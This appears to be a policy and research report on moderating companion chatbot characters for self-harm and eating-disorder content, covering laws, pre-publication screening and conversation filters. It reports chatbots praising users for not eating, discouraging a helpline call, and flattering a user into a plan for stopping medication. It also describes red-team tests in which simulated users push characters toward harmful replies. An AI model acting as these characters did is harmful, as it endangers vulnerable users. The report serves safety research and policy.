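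In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes content restrictions and blanket bans on chatbots for minors. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues that such laws define harm vaguely and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards, including measures for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

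The evidence is limited on both sides. The research Sonneville described concerns older media, and the evidence that dark roleplay has benefits comes largely from users' own accounts. Still, most of the objections are to banning the subject rather than its promotion. Ilse's story works without her urging the user to copy her, so a ban on promotion limits her creator little.

A sensible policy would ban characters that promote self-harm or disordered eating, allow labelled fiction for adults, and allow support characters only after someone had tested their replies. JanitorAI's rules already come close to this on promotion and fiction, but its self-harm policy does not mention support characters.

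### What the law adds

Platform rules set out what creators and users may do, while the main laws place duties on the company. Some of these laws apply to the character, some to the conversation, and some only to minors' access.

| Law | In force | The character | The conversation | Minors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's age-restricted material codes | Mostly from 9 March 2026 | Where a minor could reach it | Where a minor could generate harmful material | Yes |
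| UK Online Safety Act | 17 March 2025 for illegal content; 25 July 2025 for children's safety | Yes, if users share it | Yes, if users share the character | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | Yes, if public | Unclear | General duty to protect minors |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No | Yes, for all ages | No ban, but extra duties for known minors |
| State laws due in 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Not directly | Yes | Varies by state |

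#### Australia

Australia's codes require companies to keep under-18s away from some material that adults may lawfully see, including pornography, high-impact violence and content relating to self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. Services must put age checks on their highest-risk features. Medium-risk services without age checks need extra protections to prevent children from generating the material. The codes therefore affect both which characters a child can open and what those characters may say to the child. eSafety says the maximum penalty is A$49.5 million per breach. App stores had until 9 September 2026 to assess their risks and determine which obligations applied to them.

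Some companies responded by restricting who could use their services. Character.AI ended its chat service for Australian under-18s in early 2026. Chai told eSafety that it had stopped offering free access in Australia as of 8 March, the day before most of the codes took effect. Chub AI had already blocked Australian users in October 2025. These steps may protect Australian children, but they do not remove Maren, and an Australian adult could still chat with her on any platform that allowed her.

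#### United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 treats content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders differently for adults and children. Encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a criminal offence, and platforms have duties to deal with illegal content whatever the user's age. The Act creates no separate offence of encouraging an eating disorder, so adults may lawfully see much pro-anorexia content. Services that children are likely to use must prevent them from seeing content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, deliberate self-injury or an eating disorder. The Act puts this content, along with pornography, in the category with the strictest duties.

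The Act mainly regulates content that users share with one another. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom, the UK regulator, wrote that the Act covers services where users can make chatbots and offer them to other users, and that what those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. On that reading, the duties apply both to Maren's record and to everything she says. They apply less clearly to an app like Nomi, because its users cannot share characters. Under the Act as Parliament passed it, a private companion could therefore fall outside duties that would apply to the same character on Character.AI.

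#### European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act relies on other EU and national laws to define illegal content, so pro-ana content is illegal only where one of those laws prohibits it. The Act requires platforms to enforce their own terms diligently and to give creators clear and specific reasons when they remove their content. JanitorAI promises creators only "a general reason", which may not meet this requirement for creators in the EU.

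Platforms that minors can use must also take proportionate steps to keep them safe, although small companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to users' mental health. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users worldwide in October 2024, less than half that threshold.

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and distributes it to the public. A public character record fits that definition, but a reply that the platform's own model writes to one person fits much less well, so it is unclear how far the Act applies to the conversation.

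#### California and other US states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a company from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the company maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis message for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the company must publish the details on its website. These requirements apply to adult users as well as minors.

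When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The company must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but the law does not bar minors from the platform.

The law does not mention eating disorders, so it covers Maren only if a court treats disordered eating as self-harm. It also does not require a company to remove any character, so a platform could leave a suicide-themed confidant online and still comply if its protocol reliably prevented harmful replies. JanitorAI's ban on encouraging suicide is stricter in this respect because it applies to the character's text before anyone starts a chat.

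More state laws take effect on 1 January 2027, including laws in Washington and Oregon. Several recently enacted state laws require companies to use "evidence-based methods" to detect users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. None sets a threshold at which the company must end a chat. Roleplay makes detection especially hard. If a user playing a grieving knight says he has no reason to live, the message may be fiction, a cry for help or both. Showing a crisis message every time will interrupt a lot of stories, but a company may respond too late if it waits until it is certain.

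These laws will not set a national standard for what companies owe users. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026 and warned that such varied rules would be hard to follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children. The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harms to minors and publish the results of safety tests. The duty would cover how a company designs and runs its product, so a company that did nothing about characters like Maren could find it hard to argue that a crisis message was enough.

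If the sale of Character.AI goes through, under-18s' accounts will not transfer to the buyer, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. That would remove the minors the company knows about, but not those who gave a false age. California's extra duties would not protect them either, because those duties apply only when the company knows a user is a minor.

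## Review before a character is published

Character.AI and JanitorAI both forbid characters like Maren, the invented running coach whose definition instructs the model to praise users for missing meals. Her creator can ignore the rules, so a platform that wants to keep her away from users has to check her record. If it rejects her before publication, nobody but her creator ever chats with her. Moderators have less evidence at that stage because there are no user reports or real conversations, but they can read her hidden definition.

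Checks range from a blocklist, which costs almost nothing, to human approval, which can cost more than a dollar per character. A platform can run the cheap checks on every character and save the expensive ones for characters that look suspicious.

### Blocklists

A blocklist can flag prohibited terms while the creator is still filling in the form. Character.AI has said it screens user-made characters with industry-standard and custom blocklists. A custom list can include pro-ana vocabulary, which a general list of slurs and swear words would probably lack.

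Kieserman and colleagues concluded that Character.AI enforces its keyword filter inconsistently. Their evidence is a single character described as a "pedophile", so it doesn't show how often the filter fails. The word may not have been on the filter's list, or the company may have added it after the creator published the character. A platform can catch characters published before a word was added by rechecking existing characters whenever it updates its list.

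Adding more words to a blocklist can also reject harmless characters. A filter that rejected the word "suicide" would have stopped many of the openly suicide-themed characters that Futurism found on Character.AI, but it would also stop a story about a grieving family. A list of eating-disorder terms would stop Theo, the invented older brother who mentions his recovery, but pass Maren, whose record never mentions an eating disorder. Except for phrases with no innocent use, a blocklist is better used to choose records for closer review than to reject them.

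### Text and image classifiers

A text classifier processes whole passages, so it might catch Maren. It needs more computing power than a blocklist but still no human labour, and the platform has to run it on every field of the record.

General safety classifiers make a lot of mistakes. Wei and colleagues tested three of them on the 500 answers that they had labelled by hand:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
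|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 82% | 95% |
| MD-Judge | 85% | 88% |
| WildGuard | 79% | 72% |

The published figures imply that the three classifiers wrongly flagged between 19% and 26% of the safe answers. The questions were meant to provoke unsafe answers, so ordinary character records should cause fewer false alarms. Still, roleplay platforms host a lot of dark fiction, and a classifier trained on general text may not handle it well.

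An image classifier checks the character's picture. It may recognise a graphic image of an injury, but a picture of a very thin person could show a pro-ana character, a patient in a hospital drama or a fashion model, so the platform would need to consider the picture together with the character's text.

It is hard to tell which platforms use classifiers before a character is published. Character.AI says in its guidelines, as archived by ConductAtlas, that it filters harmful content through "both automated moderation and human review". The automated moderation could include classifiers, but Character.AI does not say whether the checks happen before or after publication.

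### A language model that reads the whole record

A language model can judge the purpose of a character's record, which often matters more than its wording. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024. Users publish custom GPTs there, which are versions of ChatGPT that they have configured. Like a character on a companion platform, a custom GPT consists of a user's instructions and the company's model.

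*GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected 755,297 custom GPTs between March and October 2024. The researchers used a small version of GPT-4o to score how likely each GPT was to fall into each of 11 forbidden categories, such as fraud or hate speech, based on its name, description and suggested opening questions. They ran the scoring three times and averaged the results, and 3,166 GPTs scored above the cutoff of 0.70. Two researchers then read those 3,166 and agreed that 2,051 broke the rules, or 0.27% of the collection.

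The researchers chose a language model because simpler methods confuse GPTs that have similar descriptions but opposite purposes. For example, a GPT that detects fake news has a very similar description to one that generates it, but only the second breaks the rules. Simpler methods could also confuse Theo with a pro-ana character, since both talk about eating disorders.

The researchers labelled 459 GPTs by hand to choose the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.70 gave 74% precision and 83% recall. Raising it to 0.90 would have improved precision only to 81% and reduced recall to 21%. A platform therefore can't always get rid of false alarms by raising the cutoff.

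The recall of 83% is also too high, because the calculation covers only 459 GPTs that the model scored at 0.5 or above and leaves out any harmful ones it scored lower. Shen and colleagues mention an earlier study whose researchers read 1,000 GPTs themselves and found eight that broke the rules, or 0.8%. That is three times the share that the language model and its two reviewers found. The earlier researchers may have used a broader definition, but the model may also have missed many harmful GPTs.

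A companion platform could afford to give the model more to read, including the definition. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) gives a GPT-4o price of $2.50 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the longest definition Character.AI allows, around 5,000 words, would cost less than two cents. Most records are much shorter.

None of the 11 categories has self-harm or eating disorders in its name, so the results don't show how well a language model would find characters like Maren. A record check also cannot catch a character that gives harmful replies despite having harmless written text, and it is less reliable when creators disguise a character's purpose.

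It can also make the opposite mistake. Shen and colleagues tried the suggested opening questions on the GPTs they had identified. Among GPTs that used no extra tools, the share of questions answered ranged from 46% for hate speech to 94% for government decisions such as asylum cases. Some of these GPTs advertised things that OpenAI's model refused to do.

### Test conversations

The most direct way to find out how a character behaves is to have another language model talk to it. Rodriguez and colleagues tested 782 custom GPTs this way, which they found by searching the store for words related to romance, hacking and academic work. For each GPT, GPT-4o wrote five direct requests that fitted the GPT's name and description and would break OpenAI's rules if answered. GPT-4o then judged each reply against a detailed version of the rules. A GPT failed if any of its replies broke them.

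| Type of custom GPT | Failed the test |
|---|---|
| Romantic | 98.0% |
| Academic | about two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | 7.4% |
| All 782 | 58.7% |

OpenAI prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, so nearly all the romantic GPTs failed the test because of behavior that is expected of characters on a companion platform. The test did not cover self-harm.

Writing the requests and judging the replies cost $10.06 in total, or just over a cent per GPT. A platform would also have to pay for the GPTs' replies, which this figure excludes, but tests could still be cheap enough to run on a large share of new characters.

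The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. In Juneja and Lomidze's simulations, two neutral Character.AI characters gave harmful replies 35.7% of the time. If each reply independently had that chance of being harmful, a neutral character would give at least one harmful reply in a five-reply test 89% of the time. A platform that asked difficult questions and rejected characters for a single harmful reply would reject almost every character.

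Rodriguez and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem when they put the same requests to GPT-4 without customisation. It failed in 348 of the 382 cases where a custom GPT had failed, so the builder's customisation made a difference in at most 34 of them.

A fairer test would compare each new character with a plain character on the same model. If Theo encourages a user to skip meals no more often than Bram the Clockmaker does, his creator has done nothing wrong, and rejecting him would achieve little because the platform would need to fix its model. If Theo does it far more often, something in his record is probably the cause.

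Roleplay also makes replies hard to judge. Three of the researchers separately labelled a sample of 30 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.83 when the request was direct but only 0.13 when it was part of a story or roleplay. The researchers then left story and roleplay requests out of the main test, but a roleplay platform can't do that, because most of its conversations are stories.

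Five single questions would also be too few to catch a false recovery helper, which may behave well until a user asks for a helpline. A platform could adapt the method of Juneja and Lomidze, whose simulated users talked for up to 15 turns. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed its model, since a character that passes on one model may fail on the next.

### Human approval

A human reviewer can consider the picture, every text field and the results of any test together. Rodriguez and colleagues put the wage cost of a five-minute review in the UK at about $1.25, roughly 100 times what they spent on each automated test. Five minutes would not be enough for every record, since the longest definition that Character.AI allows would take about 20 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Reviewers who read harmful material all day may also suffer psychological strain.

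Human reviewers also disagree with each other. The two researchers who read the GPTs flagged in *GPTracker* agreed about 86% of the time, even though they had written definitions to follow and had worked on the project together. Ilse, the boarding-school student with an eating disorder, would probably divide reviewers more than a GPT that sells hacking tools. A platform could ask for a second opinion before rejecting a character, but that would double the work of reviewing it.

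OpenAI says it uses automated and human review for its GPT Store. Human reviewers probably see only some of the GPTs. Users created more than three million in the two months before the store opened, and spending five minutes on each would have taken 250,000 hours. Many of those GPTs were never public, but reviewing even a tenth of them would have required a large team.

### Predicting unsafe characters from their traits

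Wei and colleagues built a model that uses characters' traits, such as job and personality, rather than conversations with them, to predict which ones are less safe. They presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. The model achieved an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean perfect precision and recall.

To get the traits, the researchers gave each character's name, tags, description and opening scene to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. It labelled each character's gender, age, race, appearance, occupation, personality, setting and relationship to the user. It also labelled whether the character likes the user and whether the character is a victim of some harm. The researchers turned each label into a yes-or-no feature and added features for whether the character was popular and whether the platform let it produce adult content.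 They checked 100 characters by hand and agreed with Gemini's labels for 96.

The model also learned from examples of safer and less safe characters in the researchers' benchmark, where each character had answered 50 questions. The researchers labeled a character "unsafer" if its share of unsafe answers was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and "safer" if it was below the mean. They dropped the characters in between.

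They then trained six types of model on 80% of the remaining characters and tested them on the other 20%. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did best, but the other five were close behind, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.80. Predicting particular kinds of unsafe answer was harder. The best F1 scores for the benchmark's 16 categories ranged from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats.

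The model would probably score below 0.81 in practice. Dropping the middle group made the test easier, and that group was about a third of all characters if the scores followed a bell curve. A platform would have to decide about those characters too. The labels are also imprecise, because a character that gives unsafe answers 65% of the time could easily score anywhere from 52% to 78% on 50 questions. Popularity was also one of the model's 12 most important features, but it can't be measured for a character that nobody has used yet.

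The model may also have learned to recognise platforms. Every character counted as adult on five of the 16 platforms, and none did on Character.AI or Talkie. The labels appear to use raw scores, not adjusted for how unsafe each platform was overall. If so, the adult-content feature partly identified a character's platform, which would not help a company screening characters on its own site.

Some of the traits are misleading for self-harm and eating disorders. Characters described as weak gave unsafe answers about 8 percentage points less often than their platform's average, and victims also did slightly better than average. A frail character who is starving herself and invites the user to join her might therefore be scored as low risk. Being overweight, being female and being European were all among the 12 most important features, but a platform could hardly justify holding back a character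 because its creator described it as overweight, especially when the aim is to prevent eating disorders.

Wei and colleagues suggest using the predictions to warn users, let them filter search results, and advise creators while they write. Mistakes matter less in these uses than in a system that rejected characters, because a creator who gets a mistaken warning can ignore it.

### Why most flagged characters are harmless

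A classifier's precision, the share of flagged characters that are harmful, falls when harmful characters are rare. On a large platform, this leaves reviewers with many harmless characters to check. Suppose users submit 1,000,000 characters, of which 1,000 (0.1%) promote self-harm or disordered eating. A classifier that catches 80% of the harmful characters and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones would flag 800 harmful characters and 19,980 harmless ones, a precision of about 4%.

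| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,780 | 979,220 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 20,780 flagged characters are harmful, a precision of 3.8%. The classifier wrongly flags only 2% of harmless characters, but there are 999 harmless characters for every harmful one.

If a person spent five minutes on each flagged character, reviewing the whole batch would take about 1,730 hours and cost around $26,000. A reviewer would spend more than two hours checking 26 characters to find one that was harmful. After approving 25 harmless characters in a row, they may approve the next one out of habit. The other 200 harmful characters would never reach a reviewer.

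If users create 200,000 characters a day, a rate consistent with what Character.AI told Futurism, the company would need about 43 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day to keep up. A large company could afford that, but many smaller platforms could not.

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless characters that the check wrongly flags. The next table keeps recall at 80% and uses rates suggested by the studies above:

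| False-positive rate | Roughly matches | Characters flagged | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | General classifiers on difficult answers | 200,600 | 0.4% | 16,700 |
| 6% | Wei and colleagues' trait model | 60,740 | 1.3% | 5,060 |
| 2% | The example above | 20,780 | 3.8% | 1,730 |
| 0.15% | Shen and colleagues' language model | 2,300 | 35% | 190 |

The 6% is an estimate that assumes the trait model had 81% precision and 81% recall, and that a quarter of the characters in its test were unsafe. The 0.15% counts a flagged GPT as a false alarm unless both reviewers rejected it. A language model would probably do worse on companion characters, because the purpose of many of the GPTs was openly advertised. Still, the table suggests that having a language model read each record could save a platform thousands of hours of human work.

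A second automated check also helps. Suppose the platform held test conversations with the 20,780 flagged characters, and these tests also caught 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then receive 640 harmful characters and about 400 harmless ones. At the price Rodriguez and colleagues paid, the tests would cost about $260, plus the cost of the characters' replies.

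However, the two checks together would miss 360 harmful characters, compared with 200 for the first alone. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two checks that read the same record would often be wrong about the same characters, so it makes sense for the second to look at replies.

Precision also depends on the true share of harmful characters, which is still unknown. If it were 0.27%, the share of GPTs that Shen and colleagues found to break rules of any kind, the original classifier's precision would rise to about 10%, and nine in ten flagged characters would still be harmless.

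### What got past OpenAI's review

The two audits of custom GPTs found different rates of rule-breaking, 0.27% and 58.7%, mainly because they measured different things. Shen and colleagues searched the store for GPTs that openly advertised a forbidden use. Rodriguez and colleagues picked GPTs from topics likely to cause trouble and counted any that gave even one bad answer. Neither figure shows how often OpenAI's review fails, because the researchers couldn't see how many GPTs the company had rejected.

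The lower figure is in some ways more worrying because those 2,051 GPTs could be identified from their names, descriptions or opening questions. The researchers found them with a small, inexpensive model and two readers. OpenAI could have done the same before publication, but many of the GPTs had been in the store for months.

OpenAI could also act quickly when it had a list. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs on 11 September 2024, and two weeks later 1,316 of them were gone. When Rodriguez and colleagues provided their evidence, however, OpenAI thanked them but asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form, which was impractical for so many. Two weeks later, seven were gone.

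### Before or after publication

The main advantage of checking a character before publication is that moderators can act before any user is harmed. The first person to chat with Maren might be a teenager looking for exactly that kind of coach. Before publication, nobody has grown attached to the character, and the creator can still change it easily.

Reviewing every character before publication is inefficient, though, because most get little use. In Shen and colleagues' collection, 89% of the GPTs that followed the rules had 100 interactions or fewer. A platform that delayed human review until a GPT passed 100 interactions would save about nine-tenths of the work. Companion platforms would need a different cutoff, because one person can exchange 100 messages with a character in an evening and may have had a long conversation about not eating before anyone reviews it.

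Approval can also go out of date. Creators keep editing their characters, and Shen and colleagues saw frequent updates to both harmless and rule-breaking GPTs. A platform that checks a record only once could approve a harmless Maren and never see the lines about food that her creator adds a week later. Platforms need to repeat the automatic checks after every edit. They also need to run them on private and unlisted characters if their rules cover those, since creators may never submit these characters for public listing.

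A creator's history is of limited help. Of the builders who made rule-breaking GPTs, 92% made only one, so a policy of trusting newcomers until they broke a rule would have missed most of them. Unusual activity is a better warning sign. One builder published 97 rule-breaking GPTs in four hours, and a limit on publishing speed would have slowed that builder down.

Review before publication can delay creators' characters and reject some by mistake. The creators Kieserman and colleagues studied had made an average of 17 characters each. With a 2% false-positive rate, someone who made 17 harmless characters would have about a 29% chance of the classifier flagging at least one, if its mistakes were random. In practice, the mistakes would mostly affect people who write about illness, recovery or grief. If the platform rejected every flagged character without human review, it would reject 25 harmless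 characters for each harmful one.

Strict screening could also make the remaining characters duller. In slides for the NDSS talk, Wei describes a trade-off between safety and both authentic characters and creative freedom, and points out that many characters are supposed to be unsafe in some respect. A villain, for example, sometimes has to be cruel. That is a good argument for letting villains threaten the hero, but it does little to justify letting a running coach tell a real user to stop eating.

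A reasonable compromise is to run the automatic checks on every record, immediately publish the characters that pass, and hold the rest for a person to review. In the worked example, about 98% of creators would wait only for the automatic checks. When the platform holds a character, it should tell the creator which rule is in question and provide a way to reply, because most of these creators will have done nothing wrong.

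## Filters during the conversation

A character can pass every check before publication and still give a harmful reply, so platforms can also filter the conversation. They can check each message before the model receives it (an input check), each reply before the user sees it (an output check), or both.

### One message through the system

Suppose Jo, the violinist, is chatting with Bram the Clockmaker. She stops talking about her watch, writes that she has hardly eaten since yesterday and is proud of it, and asks him to help her keep going.

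The platform checks Jo's message first. A blocklist won't flag it if she uses only ordinary words. A classifier is more likely to flag it, particularly if it also processes her earlier messages. If either flags the message, the platform can refuse to deliver it. ConductAtlas has archived a Character.AI notice telling users that a message may not meet the guidelines and "wasn't sent". The platform can also show Jo a crisis message and let the chat continue, add a safety instruction to the prompt, or pass her message to a different model.

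If the message gets through, the model replies as Bram, who might put down his tools and ask whether Jo is all right. But the neutral characters that Juneja and Lomidze tested often supported risky plans, so suppose Bram instead praises Jo's willpower and promises to keep her company.

The platform then checks the reply. The classifier needs Jo's message too, because "I'm proud of you, keep going" is dangerous here but harmless if she has been practising the piano. If the classifier flags the reply, the platform can block it, have the model write another, or substitute a safer one. It can also show a crisis message or escalate the case. eSafety mentions stopping the chat and alerting safety staff as possible responses.

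Output checks are especially useful for characters whose records look harmless. When the "virtual boyfriend" forbade Futurism's testers to call a helpline, the harm was in its reply, and an input check would have missed it because the testers had only mentioned the helpline. An output check can catch such a reply whether the creator, the model or the user is responsible for it, but only after someone has started chatting.

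### What four companies told eSafety

eSafety asked Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi which of their models had these checks between July and September 2025. The answers are the companies' own, and eSafety did not test them. The table covers self-harm material, which eSafety defines to include suicide and eating disorders.

| Company | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | All models | All relevant models |
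| Chai | 33% of models checked, 22% unchecked, 11% hosted by a partner | 22% checked, 11% unchecked |
| Chub AI | None | None |
| Nomi | 50% checked, 50% unchecked | Either 17% or 83% unchecked |

The percentages are shares of all the models a company uses. Where they do not add up to 100, the rest are models that eSafety considered outside the question, such as those that only turn text into speech.

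Character.AI reported the fullest coverage. It used classifiers on both users' messages and characters' replies, and outside its under-18 service it also checked users' messages against blocklists. But it directed adults to help only when their own message matched a list of terms related to suicide or self-harm, so an adult who described their distress in other words might get no crisis message. For under-18s, a classifier that checked the character's replies could also trigger the referral.

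Chai used a classifier to identify the user's intent. When it detected an intention to self-harm, Chai switched to a different model, whose reply made clear that the message was not appropriate for the service. Chai also used a reward model, which scores replies, to prevent harmful replies from the chat models it hosted itself. An outside partner hosted another Chai model and, according to Chai, checked users' messages but not the model's replies.

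Chub AI did not check messages or replies for self-harm. It relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, which is a weak safeguard against a character that encourages starvation.

Nomi used classifiers and blocklists on some models, but its proprietary model was among those with no input check for self-harm. That could matter more than the 50% figure suggests, because a company may run most of its chats on one model. Nomi told eSafety that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress and respond to it without a separate tool.

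eSafety's report contradicts itself about Nomi's output checks. The main text says that Nomi did not check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models. The description of the accompanying chart says that it did check them on 17% and used no tools on the other 83%. Nomi's percentages fit a total of six models, so the question is probably whether one model lacked a check or only one had it. The figures for pornography are reversed in the same way, at 33%, which suggests that someone confused "checked" with "unchecked" throughout one of the two passages. Nothing else in the report shows which passage is right.

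The report is also inconsistent about Chai. Its key findings say that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, but it later quotes Chai as saying that its substitute model provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety may have counted only a separate notice as directing someone to help, or Chai may have been describing something it introduced later. The report lists real-time redirection of harmful prompts among the changes companies had made or planned since receiving the notices.

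Coverage does not measure how well the filters work. Chub AI had no error rates for its tools, and Nomi had no current ones. Chai described its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measures precision and recall, but eSafety's report does not give the results.

### When a crisis message appears

A crisis message is the mildest response a filter can trigger, since the chat can continue after it appears. In December 2024, Character.AI announced that it would show a message directing users to a suicide prevention line in certain cases where it detected language about suicide or self-harm, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

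Lists of terms can miss even plain statements. When Futurism's testers told a Character.AI character that they could not stop harming themselves, the character asked why they couldn't, and no helpline notice appeared. A language model might have detected that message, but language models can miss less direct ones. The Future of Privacy Forum describes pilot studies in which they responded well to explicit statements of suicidal intent but inconsistently to vague or passive ones. One model treated a remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

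The content of the crisis message also matters. A suicide line may seem irrelevant to Jo, who feels proud of not eating and has not mentioned wanting to die. An eating disorder service would suit her better. A crisis message also leaves the reply below it unchanged. If the platform shows Jo a helpline and then lets Bram praise her willpower, she gets contradictory advice and may find Bram's more appealing.

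Some companies therefore change the reply too. Chai's *Safety Center*, an undated page describing its current protocol, says that Chai scans every message for self-harm content. When it finds some, it refuses to reply or substitutes a safer response, and it shows a notice about crisis services to users who express an intention to self-harm. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) calls for the company's companion, Pi, to make the referral within the conversation by acknowledging the user's distress, encouraging them to seek support and directing them to local crisis services. This is easier for Pi, which always speaks as itself, than for a platform where the reply might have to come from a fictional character.

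### Why long chats are harder

A model that responds well at first may respond badly later in a conversation. The Consumer Federation of America and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested this with therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI and published the conversations in January 2026. One tester played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressants. The tester had one chat of about 100 to 200 messages with each of five characters.

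All five flattered the user, and two eventually supported coming off the medication and provided a plan for doing so. One of these two, a therapist character, changed its position several times:

| Message | The therapist character's response |
|---|---|
| 48th | Asked about side effects and whether the user had talked to their doctor |
| 63rd | Called the user's wish to stop brave |
| 68th | Warned about stopping suddenly and recommended a doctor's guidance |
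| 97th | Gave a schedule for reducing the dose |
| 115th | Suggested forgetting "the professional advice for a moment" |
| 120th | Told the user to trust their instincts |

The psychiatrist character resisted until about the 149th message. A tester who stopped after 50 messages would have concluded that both characters were fairly responsible.

AI companies have described the same problem. The Consumer Federation of America quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI said parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. It also quotes the head of Anthropic's AI psychiatry team, who said that the text already in a long chat influences the next reply more than the model's original sense of how an assistant behaves. An instruction such as "never encourage self-harm" has a similar weakness if it appears only at the start of the prompt, because a long chat contains far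 more text than either the instruction or the character's record.

Five chats with one tester are limited evidence, though. The user also became more determined as the chats went on, so persistence may have mattered more than length. A tester could separate the two by asking the later questions at the start of a new chat. The chats were about medication, so the results do not show that Character.AI's self-harm filters weaken.

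A separate output check that evaluates each reply afresh need not weaken, even after 150 messages of sympathetic talk. This is a good reason to use one instead of relying on the model's own training, as Nomi largely did. But a filter that processes only the latest reply cannot distinguish Bram praising Jo's scales from Bram praising her fasting, so it needs at least some of the recent conversation.

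### CompanionSafe

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a filter designed for this kind of conversation. The researchers built a test to make AI companions fail, then trained the filter on the failures.

The test covers 135 harmful behaviours in 13 categories. Seventeen of the behaviours concern self-harm and suicide, and other categories include manipulation, control and infidelity. The researchers created 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character and a scenario meant to provoke one of the behaviours. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and pressed for the harmful response. Ten models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, each played the character in every setting without being told what the test measured.

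A further model judged whether the character showed the harmful behaviour at any point. Its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 390 dialogues. The share of unsafe dialogues, averaged across the ten models, rose with length:

| Exchanges in the dialogue | Unsafe dialogues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 28.1% |

Only 16% of the unsafe seven-exchange dialogues became unsafe in the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of these failures. The higher failure rate in longer dialogues does not prove that the models' safeguards weakened, since each added exchange gives a character another chance to fail. If each exchange carried an independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of the seven-exchange dialogues would be unsafe, far more than the researchers found.

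At seven exchanges, the unsafe share was 5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% for Qwen3-32B, an older open model. A platform might therefore prevent more harm by switching to a safer model than by adding a filter to an unsafe one.

To train the CompanionGuard filter, Liao and colleagues found the first harmful reply in each failed dialogue. They used the conversation up to the previous reply as a safe example, and the same conversation with the harmful reply added as an unsafe one. The filter could then learn to distinguish a harmful reply from the tense conversation before it. A version trained on whole dialogues wrongly flagged 46% of safe examples, compared with 27% for the final version.

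CompanionGuard had an F1 score of 0.77 on dialogues from the same test that were not used to train it. Llama Guard 3, the general-purpose filter it is based on, scored no higher than 0.35. Qwen3Guard, which had the highest recall in Wei and colleagues' comparison of classifiers, scored 0.56. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were slightly better than CompanionGuard at separating safe from unsafe replies, but worse at identifying the type of harm. For self-harm and suicide, their F1 scores were 0.44 and 0.40, partly because a harmful reply counted as a miss if they put it in the wrong category.

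The filter did much worse on real conversations. The researchers tried it on CompanionHarm, a collection of 1,391 labelled examples from real companion chats. The published scores imply these rates:

| | Simulated dialogues | CompanionHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples caught | 74% | 32% |
| Safe examples wrongly flagged | 27% | 8% |

It therefore missed about two-thirds of the harmful examples in CompanionHarm. Its F1 score was higher on a second set of real conversations, at 0.59 compared with 0.42 on CompanionHarm. Neither result measures self-harm detection separately. None of the 13 categories mentions eating disorders by name, though the self-harm category includes deliberately impairing one's physical well-being.

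Even an 8% false-alarm rate would be too high for blocking replies automatically. In a chat with 50 harmless replies, the filter would flag four on average. CompanionGuard could still help choose which conversations need a slower, more careful check.

### Interrupting a story or a confession

False alarms interrupt fiction, and a clumsy response can hurt someone who really is in distress. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) describes both problems, drawing on interviews with 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025.

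One participant said ChatGPT had switched to a safety response with a different tone and a blue badge underneath. The participant compared this to a punishment and said, "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling." Another said filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health. A third preferred the fixed banners in Google's Gemini, which give medical and legal warnings without changing how the chatbot talks.

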